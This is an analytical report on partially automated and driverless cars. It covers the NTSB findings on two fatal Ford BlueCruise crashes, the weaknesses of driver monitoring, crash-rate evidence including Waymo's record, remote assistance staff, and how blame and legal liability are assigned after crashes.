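Eight days after the first crash, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a 23-year-old woman was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Hands-free BlueCruise was holding her Mach-E at 71 to 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another driver swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers.

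Moments later, the Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both cars then struck a passing Toyota Corolla. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. The Ford's sensors had identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and with too little confidence to trigger emergency braking.

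The monitoring system warned the Ford driver once, 26 seconds before the crash, and detected her eyes on the road 3 seconds later. For the final 5 seconds, it classified her gaze as directed at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. An image from 2 seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her left hand around a dark, rectangular object that resembles a phone.

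Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. It can estimate where her eyes are pointing, but it cannot see an object between the steering wheel and the windscreen. If a phone is in her line of sight to the road, her eyes point in almost the same direction whether she looks at the phone or past it. The software put both in the windscreen zone.

NTSB investigators tested this explanation in November 2024, in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford site. They matched a stand-in driver's position to the crash image and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently classed his gaze as on the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, it correctly placed his gaze outside the windscreen zone. He was 3 inches taller than the woman in the crash, so the match may not have been exact.

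The test shows only that she could have used a phone without getting a warning. She was not calling or texting when the crash happened, and neither police nor the NTSB could examine what else was on the phone. Such evidence is often missing. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) used data from safe-driving apps and found that drivers had been using their phones shortly before 7 to 8 percent of crashes. Police reports on the same crashes recorded phone use in less than 1 percent.

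Better phone detection might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and she had also used cannabis. At 71 mph she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds at most before the crash, and the swerving car may have blocked her view for part of that time. At 45 mph she would have had nearly 8 seconds.

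### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB found that the San Antonio crash happened because the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and failed to respond. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB blamed alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have made worse, and distraction, probably by a phone. It again cited overreliance on the automation, this time along with misuse. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting technology properly with BlueCruise. The car had a cruise control that could follow speed limits, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it, and drivers could set that cruise control to exceed the limit by up to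 20 mph.

The NTSB criticised Ford's driver monitoring system at length but did not mention driver monitoring in the official cause of either crash. This distinction is reasonable because investigators could show that the system had rated two inattentive drivers as attentive, but not that either driver would have responded to a better warning.

The NTSB recommended that the monitoring in Ford's new vehicles count short glances over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time warnings so that drivers spend less time looking away. It also asked Ford to prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and to limit speeding.

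The board has no power to impose these changes, so it asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. It also wants the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for such systems, and it repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers. In letters dated April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days.

On the day of the board's hearing, Ford said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations, according to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The first statement does not answer the NTSB's criticism, which was that Ford had designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds.

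The NTSB also gave Ford some credit for watching drivers' eyes, which is an improvement on measuring only the force on the wheel, and for using a map to stop people from using the hands-free mode on unsuitable roads.

### Whether reminders work

Reminders are very effective at getting drivers to respond. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS field study usually responded within about 3 seconds, and only about 2 percent of the reminders escalated to a stronger warning. But drivers could respond by just nudging the wheel, and they grew less attentive around the time of the reminders as the month went on.

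In the Volvo study, the drivers whose cars had updated attention reminders were the most distracted with Pilot Assist on, but they also differed from the other groups in ways that could hide a benefit. Neither study compared drivers who received reminders with similar drivers who received none, which would be the best way to measure the benefit.

In a larger attempt to improve reminders, Tesla's December 2023 recall sent cars a software update with more warnings and alerts. According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, NHTSA later found that some of the changes took effect only if drivers opted in, and that drivers could reverse them. An optional safeguard will be least effective for drivers who want to avoid it, because they can leave it off.

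### Ratings and legal requirements

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covered 14 systems, of which one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. In one test, a driver using a hands-free system deliberately looked away while holding a foam block about the size of a phone. To meet the requirements, a system had to:

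- give two kinds of warning, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds;
- add a third kind or start slowing the car within 20 seconds;
- start slowing the car within 35 seconds if the driver still did not respond, call for help, and refuse to restart the automation during that drive.

Lexus Teammate sounded its first alert after 4 seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems gave no double warning within the first 15 seconds. The full results in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* show how uneven the systems were:

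| System | Driver monitoring | Reminders | Emergency procedures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |
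| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |

The overall rating also depends on factors such as whether the automation works with seat belts unfastened or emergency braking switched off, and BlueCruise did worst on these. Tesla's results come from software that predates the December 2023 recall.

BlueCruise had one of the best monitoring scores and a good rating for reminders, yet it was the system involved in both fatal crashes. The tests partly explain this, because Ford's timer goes off when a driver looks away continuously, but the driver in San Antonio kept looking up. In the foam block test, IIHS found that Ford's system did not detect when the driver's hands were occupied, a weakness relevant to the Philadelphia crash.

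Ten seconds is also a generous limit. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 300 metres in that time, and IIHS itself says that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash.

Europe is stricter. According to the NTSB, the European Union has required new models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to have systems that warn distracted drivers. These systems must track the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but a carmaker needs eye tracking to earn the top rating. The tests cover phone use, including when the driver holds the phone near the top of the steering wheel.

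United Nations rules, which many countries apply, also cover driver monitoring. Regulation 171 requires Level 2 systems to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate their warnings if not. At Level 3 the driver may look away, so Regulation 157 requires the car to check only whether the driver is available to take over. The car can judge this from signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls.

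The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one. In 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could write a standard on its own. NHTSA presented its first research results that November.

### Eyes on the road and mind elsewhere

Even a perfect eye tracker would not show whether a driver understands what she sees. On the Swedish test track, some drivers watched the object and still hit it because they expected the car to avoid it.

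Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too, according to the Associated Press's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. A camera is poorly suited to detecting whether a driver's mind has wandered. Software could look for the narrower visual scanning typical of daydreaming, but an attentive driver on a straight, empty road may also have little reason to look around.

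The NTSB regards driver monitoring as only one approach and thinks it is better to design automation that keeps drivers involved. Its main example is shared steering, where drivers can feel that the car does not hold the lane perfectly and so have a reason to keep steering. A hands-free system loses this benefit.

### The cost of false alarms

A stricter monitoring system catches more distracted drivers, but it also warns more drivers who are paying attention. Suppose a system checks a driver every 30 seconds during a two-hour trip, and she is distracted in 12 of the 240 checks. If it catches 90 percent of those lapses and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other checks, she will get about 11 correct warnings and 11 false ones. She may start to ignore them all, or switch the system off if she can.

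Some warnings seem false even when the eye tracker is accurate, because drivers sometimes have a good reason to look away from the road ahead, such as checking over their shoulder before changing lanes. Ford's system treats the side windows as inattentive zones, which does little harm with a 5-second timer that resets easily. But if a system kept a running total of time spent looking away, several careful mirror checks in heavy traffic could use up much of the allowance unless the software made an exception for them.

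One remedy is to take the traffic situation into account. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this with 91 students in a desktop simulator. Some supervised an automated car, while others drove themselves with automation ready to take over if they became distracted. The drive lasted less than three minutes and included a fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle. All the students had to do a number-memory task on a separate laptop as they went.

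One version of the backup took over whenever the driver looked away for too long, while another did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The second version made fewer unnecessary takeovers without reducing safety, and drivers were more satisfied with it. Those who supervised the automated car were more distracted and failed to respond to the obstacles more often than those who drove the car themselves, with or without the backup.

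A three-minute drive with a compulsory distraction is weak evidence of how drivers behave over months of commuting. A more basic problem with applying this idea to Level 2 is that a system that warns drivers only when it predicts a collision depends on the car to detect the hazard. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the cars did not do so in time. A system that gave no warnings when the road appeared clear would have given those drivers even fewer warnings than Ford's timer did.

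It would be safer to make monitoring stricter when the road is more dangerous. The NTSB notes that BlueCruise did not lower its warning thresholds in the Philadelphia roadworks, where the lanes were narrower and the speed limit had dropped. A car could allow only shorter glances away from the road in such places and keep its normal limit elsewhere. Drivers would then get the extra warnings, including the false ones, mainly where a lapse is most dangerous.

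## Whether supervised cars crash less, and what removing the driver changes

The two fatal BlueCruise crashes show that a disengaged driver can fail to notice a stationary car. We can't tell from them whether supervised cars crash more often than other cars, because automated steering and distance control may also prevent crashes that drivers would otherwise cause. Comparing these effects requires crash rates, and nobody has good ones for Level 2 cars. The evidence on driverless taxis is much better, but it comes from different roads.

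### What a fair comparison needs

People crash less per mile on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians, than on city streets. Drivers also use Level 2 systems mostly on motorways, and this can make a harmful system look safe. Suppose a system raises the crash rate by a fifth on both kinds of road:

| | Crashes per million miles, motorway | Crashes per million miles, city | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
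|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.1 |
| With the system on | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.6 |

Because of exposure bias, the overall rate with the system on is about half the rate without it, even though the system makes every road more dangerous. If people used the system on the same mix of roads they drive without it, the rate with it on would be 3.7, which is 20 percent higher than the rate without it.

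A fair comparison also needs the same weather, drivers and age of car. Drivers may switch automation off in heavy rain, which leaves the hardest miles in the manual total. People who buy new cars may be more careful than average, and new cars usually have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The crash totals must also cover the same kinds of crash, since a total that includes minor scrapes will look worse than one limited to crashes that set off an airbag. A crash should count against the system even if the system deactivates, or the driver grabs the wheel, a second before impact.

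### Insurance claims and police reports

Level 2 cars usually have emergency braking too, so the useful comparison is with cars that have emergency braking alone. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, made this comparison using insurance claims. According to Edmunds, BMW and Mini cars with emergency braking had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The reduction was 25 percent for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, and almost the same for those that had lane centring as well.

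The claims did not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, as CleanTechnica (2024) points out, so a benefit on motorways could be hidden by low-speed bumps elsewhere. If a system is on in only a tenth of the driving that leads to claims, a 30 percent rise or fall in crashes while it is on changes the total by just 3 percent, which is hard to detect. Finding no difference in claims therefore does not show that disengagement is harmless.

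Jessica Cicchino of IIHS instead used police reports from 17 states and looked only at crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent. In *Convenience or safety system* (2024), Nissan Rogues with ProPilot Assist had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with emergency braking alone. But the reduction was 43 percent on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system. For crashes in which the car left its lane, the reductions were 25 percent on motorways and 31 percent on slow roads. Something other than the automation must explain much of these reductions. Cars with ProPilot Assist generally had better headlights, for example, and their owners may have differed too.

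IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like power windows or heated seats. That seems right for the cars in these studies, since a large safety benefit should have shown up more strongly on motorways than on slow roads. But the BMWs dated from 2013 to 2017 and the Rogues from 2017 to 2019, and none of them offered hands-free driving.

Other HLDI work is a little more favourable. In its bulletin on ProPilot Assist, HLDI suggested that the system may have reduced losses by getting people to use adaptive cruise control more, since drivers use Level 2 systems more than adaptive cruise control alone. IIHS reported in 2018 that adding Autopilot to Tesla's Model S lowered collision claims but brought no other insurance benefit.

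In its 2026 report on BlueCruise, the NTSB called the safety benefits of Level 2 systems questionable and said any benefit must be weighed against the risk of distraction and disengagement. This is a reasonable summary, but the board had no crash rate for hands-free driving either, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

### What Ford and Tesla claim

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention. But a comparison limited to attentive drivers leaves out the crashes that disengagement causes. Ford also points to its mileage, which now includes a billion hands-free miles (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). The mileage shows that people use the system, but calculating a crash rate also requires a reliable count of crashes.

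Tesla's long-running Autopilot figures do give a rate. They compare the miles driven per crash with Autopilot on to a national average for all vehicles. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, whereas the national average is based on police reports. The two figures also cover different roads, drivers and cars, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of Autopilot.

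### Why the official count is incomplete

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A crash qualifies if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that needs towing. The 30-second window includes crashes where the system deactivated just before impact, but carmakers can only report the crashes they hear about.

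By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Nine carmakers had reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's count is about 70 times Ford's, but this is not a reliable measure of relative danger because the two companies receive different crash data. Teslas send crash data to the company, and 83 percent of its reports came from such data. Ford's cars also transmit data, but not about airbag deployments.

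Most of the Ford reports with a known source came from drivers or their representatives. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. Dividing Ford's 35 reports by its billion hands-free miles would give one crash every 29 million miles. The reports and the mileage don't quite cover the same dates and types of driving, but the bigger problem is that an unknown number of crashes are missing from the reports.

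Low crash counts at other companies are probably not due to a shortage of Level 2 cars. Lane centring was on 54 percent of 2023 models from a group of large carmakers that did not include Tesla. The NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported.

Even when a company hears of a crash, the car may not have recorded what investigators need. US rules do not require cars to record whether the automation was on. In the San Antonio crash, the main BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and in the Philadelphia crash, it was designed to keep only 2 seconds of data from before the impact. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

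The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that new Level 2 cars record this information and notify their makers of reportable crashes. That would improve the count of crashes, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the system on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report those miles, and NHTSA has not done so.

### Waymo's record without drivers

A driverless taxi has no driver whose attention can lapse. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, while other US operators publish little or none, so Waymo is the only one whose crash rate outsiders can properly calculate.

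The latest peer-reviewed comparison, Waymo's own *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It compares crash rates for eleven types of crash with human benchmarks built from state mileage data and police reports. Waymo's cars had 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians.

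*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later independent study by IIHS researchers, compares about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, from 2021 to 2024. It excludes motorways because Waymo did not run driverless cars there at the time.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that until 2025 companies had to report even minor contact, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the company reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 372 public-road crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, they kept 64, including 39 doubtful cases.

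The result depends on which crashes are counted. The 64 crashes come to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Counting all 372 would raise Waymo's rate to about 7.4 and make its cars seem almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

In the table, a ratio below 1 means that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate divided by human rate | 95% confidence interval |
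|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Causing non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The advantage is largest for crashes in which the car hits the vehicle in front, where avoiding the crash depends on noticing that vehicle and braking in time. The advantage is uncertain for crashes in which the car is hit from behind, where much depends on the other driver. There were three crashes with cyclists, which is too few to support any conclusion.

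Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in this period, but that is weak evidence that they are safer than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than them would have about a one in three chance of having none. The injury figure also overstates the automation's safety, because 31 of the 64 cars had no occupants who could be injured.

Some exposure bias may remain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's taxis probably spend more time on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe but junctions are more frequent. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because no one publishes mileage by speed limit. Still, a 68 percent difference is large, and it agrees with studies that used other methods.

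### What this says about supervised cars

The Waymo studies exclude motorways, where drivers mostly use Level 2 systems, so the two kinds of evidence come from mostly different roads. The human benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the studies do not show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver in a new car with emergency braking, or with someone supervising a Level 2 system.

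It also doesn't show that a Level 2 car would be safer without its driver. Removing the driver would prevent the crashes the driver causes, but it would also remove the person who catches the system's errors. Waymo, by contrast, built its cars to drive without a supervisor, and it chooses where they run.

Other driverless cars may not match Waymo's record. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation in the same data, but its mileage is missing, so its crash rate is unknown. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The evidence firmly supports only the conclusion that Waymo's automation crashes much less often than the average driver on city streets.

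### The people who help driverless cars

Driverless cars still get help from people working remotely. On February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote staff were in the Philippines, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Senator Edward Markey, who had pressed him for the answer, had written to seven companies the day before to ask about such staff.

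Their replies describe work ranging from answering a question to driving the car. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, limits its staff to advice and builds the lorries so that nobody can steer or brake them remotely. Waymo's staff answer questions, suggest paths around obstacles and may also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

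Tesla allows more remote driving than Waymo does. In its reply to Markey, Tesla says staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort, taking control only at 2 mph or less and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

At Waymo, a request for advice works like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It continues to control itself, whether it is moving or waiting.
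2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification.
3. The agent studies the scene and replies. On average, this takes a matter of seconds from the request.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and can reject it or wait. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path until a cyclist had passed.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

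Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests for help before an agent answers. Unlike with a Level 3 takeover request, the car keeps driving itself throughout. If the connection fails, the car should pull over without help.

### Delay and divided attention

A remote agent doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, so the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described is less serious. But the agent starts out knowing nothing about the scene. Like the people who watched Lu's traffic videos, they may miss something if they answer too soon, though a stopped car can wait for a better answer.

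On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The car sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent replied "No". The car then drove past the bus illegally, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, so crash rates would not include the mistake.

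The companies say that their cars will reject dangerous advice. This protection works for a cyclist whom the sensors can detect. It is weaker when the car needs a person to identify something, because its software is already uncertain about what the thing is. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, but the person's answer led it to wrongly drive on.

Transmission delay is easier to measure. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for its overseas ones. At 30 mph, a car moves 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and a remote driver's command would take as long again to reach it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car covers only 1.3 metres in that time, though Tesla did not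 disclose its actual delay. When an agent advises the car instead of steering it, the seconds the agent spends thinking matter more than the transmission delay.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is far too few to drive them all remotely and could be too few if many cars needed help at once. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 took out the traffic lights and left several Waymo cars stuck in the road.

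Companies also have to keep these workers alert. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and the company restricts personal devices in their workspace. Waymo bans such devices from its operations floor. Tesla uses software to detect inattentive remote operators, much as its cars monitor drivers.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo's crash rate still measures how its cars perform with whatever help they receive, but how much the rate depends on that help remains unclear. A privately owned car would need either the same support or automation that can manage without it.

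Governments have begun to regulate this work. From July 2028, California will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold US licences, and companies will have to provide technicians who can reach stranded cars, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) and Engadget. The location rule would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because it came from Michigan. A bill in Washington, DC, would address attention more directly by letting the city limit remote operators' hours and the number of cars assigned to each, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

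## Who is blamed and who is liable after a crash

The maker of a supervised (Level 2) car can blame the driver for a crash, but a company that runs driverless taxis has no driver to blame. In surveys, most people blame the driver of a supervised car first. The law also treats that driver as responsible, but the maker can still be found partly at fault. In 2025 a Florida jury found a driver who had dropped his phone two-thirds at fault for a death and Tesla one-third at fault.

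### Blame when the person and the car both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) reports how people judged imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who could overrule the first, and either driver could be a person or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, for example, the machine is the main driver and the person is the second.

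In some of the crash stories that participants judged, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that driver was the person or the machine. On 0-to-100 scales of blame and causal responsibility, that driver scored 64 points higher than the other in a study of 786 people and 58 points higher in a study of 382.

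In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Although both had failed, participants in both studies blamed the person about 17 points more than the machine. They seem to have blamed the machine less because a person was there. A machine that killed the pedestrian while driving alone scored 75.6 for blame, but one that did the same under a human supervisor scored 59.5. A carmaker could therefore avoid about 16 points of blame by adding a human supervisor.

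People consistently blamed the person more than the machine, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In three further studies it was only 3.6, 10.7 and 2.6 points, and the smallest figure came from the largest sample, of 2,000 people. The study that found 3.6 points used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it may have measured something else.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame a driver less when she is less able to prevent a crash. They gave each of 250 people one of five versions of a story in which a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and alerts the driver to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one version she had been watching the road, and in the other four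 she had been looking for a podcast, thinking about dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's on a 100-point scale. They rated her ability to avoid the crash about 23 points lower, counting both the direct effect of distraction and the effect of lower awareness. But they did not blame her less for being less able to avoid it. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones, although that figure is very uncertain. They blamed the car about 65 points less than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points less, and did not blame either more when the driver was less able to act.

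According to The Psychologist, Beckers and colleagues argue that responsibility should move from the driver to the automation or its maker if using the automation reduces the driver's ability to control the car. This argument is more persuasive when the driver's mind wandered than when the driver chose to read the news.

Some newer work suggests that people blame whoever has the job of supervising. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people sometimes blame humans more than self-driving cars, for instance when the driver actively oversees the car. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about ambulances in which nobody on board has to steer or use the pedals. For a crash on an ordinary trip, 21 held the crew on board most responsible, 8 chose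 the system or its maker, and 5 chose the fire department. Answers for emergency runs were similar.

These respondents were judging people like themselves, so they were unlikely to be looking for someone else to blame. Professional duty may explain their answers better than the crew's control over the ambulance does. One respondent said they would not use automated driving if the driver might be held responsible for a crash.

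People's answers to a questionnaire about blame may differ from their judgments about legal liability. Cho (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, has registered an experiment that compares the two, with 4,200 people in the legal group.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

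A driver who picks up her phone has little control at the moment of impact, but only because she chose to look away. That choice is itself a fault, so she seems to be a poor example of Elish's idea that people are blamed for failures they had little control over. The experiment by Beckers and colleagues helps to show whether people are blaming the choice, because some of its drivers chose their distraction and others did not. Participants blamed the driver looking for a podcast about as much as the one thinking about dinner, whereas they should have blamed the first driver more if they were blaming the choice. Even the driver who had been watching the road received far more blame than the car or its maker, as Elish's idea would predict.

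The test is imperfect because the story doesn't explain why the attentive driver failed to take over, so some participants may have assumed that she did something wrong. Awad and colleagues also found that people don't simply blame the nearest human, since participants blamed the machine when only the machine made a mistake.

In crashes on real roads, how much blame drivers deserve depends on what they were doing. A driver who was using a phone deserves some, but one whose mind wandered, or who watched the road and wrongly expected the car to brake, is much closer to Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. Even the driver with the phone can serve as a moral crumple zone if her obvious fault distracts people from the manufacturer's.

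### The driver at Level 2

Courts and police ask who was driving to decide whom to fine or prosecute and who must compensate the injured. Product liability depends instead on whether a defect in the car contributed to the injury, so the maker can be liable no matter who was driving.

Under traffic law, the person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 vehicle is the driver and must obey the rules of the road as if the system were off. George and colleagues point out that partial automation can weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, even though they remain legally accountable for it.

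If only the driver could be liable, the manufacturer would have little financial reason to keep her attentive, because the driver, her insurer and the victim would bear the cost of a lapse. A warning in the manual would protect the manufacturer from liability about as well as a good driver-monitoring camera, although recalls and safety ratings would still give it some reason to install the camera.

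### Level 3 in Germany and Britain

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 systems. A person who switches one on is still legally the driver, even while the car does all the driving. She may turn her attention away from the traffic, but she must stay alert enough to take over "without undue delay" when the car signals her to. She must also take over if she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer apply.

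The Act doesn't specify how many seconds count as undue delay. A court might have to decide whether someone who took eight seconds to put down a book and brake was careless. The takeover experiments suggest that a few reasonable people would take that long. The Act requires the car to record takeover requests and changes of control, so there should at least be evidence of when the request came.

Compensation depends much less on who was driving. In Germany the keeper of a car, usually its owner, must pay for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody was at fault. The keeper's insurer normally pays. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she was not at fault, which should be possible if she was reading as the law allows and received no request to take over. The maker is not automatically liable when a Level 3 system was driving, but the insurer can try to recover the money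 from the maker by proving that the system was defective.

Software defects may soon be easier to prove in the European Union. A directive that applies to products sold from December 9, 2026 explicitly treats software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too technically complex for the injured person to prove.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who sits where she could control the car while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The state cannot prosecute her for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible to the regulator for the driving. The user-in-charge must still stay fit to drive and keeps a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts.

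A takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, starts a transition period during which the car must keep driving safely. She keeps her immunity until she takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first. Suppose the period is 10 seconds and she does nothing. If the car hits someone after 6 seconds, she is still immune, but after 10 seconds she has the legal responsibilities of a driver.

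As a side effect of this rule, someone who takes the wheel after 2 seconds gives up her immunity 8 seconds early, when she may still have a poor idea of the traffic around her. A person who cared only about avoiding prosecution would spend most of the period looking around first, which is reasonable if the road ahead is clear.

The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions need further regulations to take effect. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, nobody in Britain can yet be a user-in-charge, and anyone using a driver assistance system is an ordinary driver.

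The difference that matters to makers is when responsibility passes to the person. If it passed as soon as the takeover request sounded, a company could protect itself by issuing one a second before a crash. The British transition period prevents this and gives the company a reason to detect trouble early. German law is less exact, but a driver who had only one second could reasonably argue that she had not delayed.

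### Driverless cars in the United States

American states have written their own rules about who counts as the driver when an automated system is driving. Florida treats the system as the operator while it is on, whether or not a person is in the car. A 2017 Texas law instead treats the system's owner as the operator for the purpose of traffic law.

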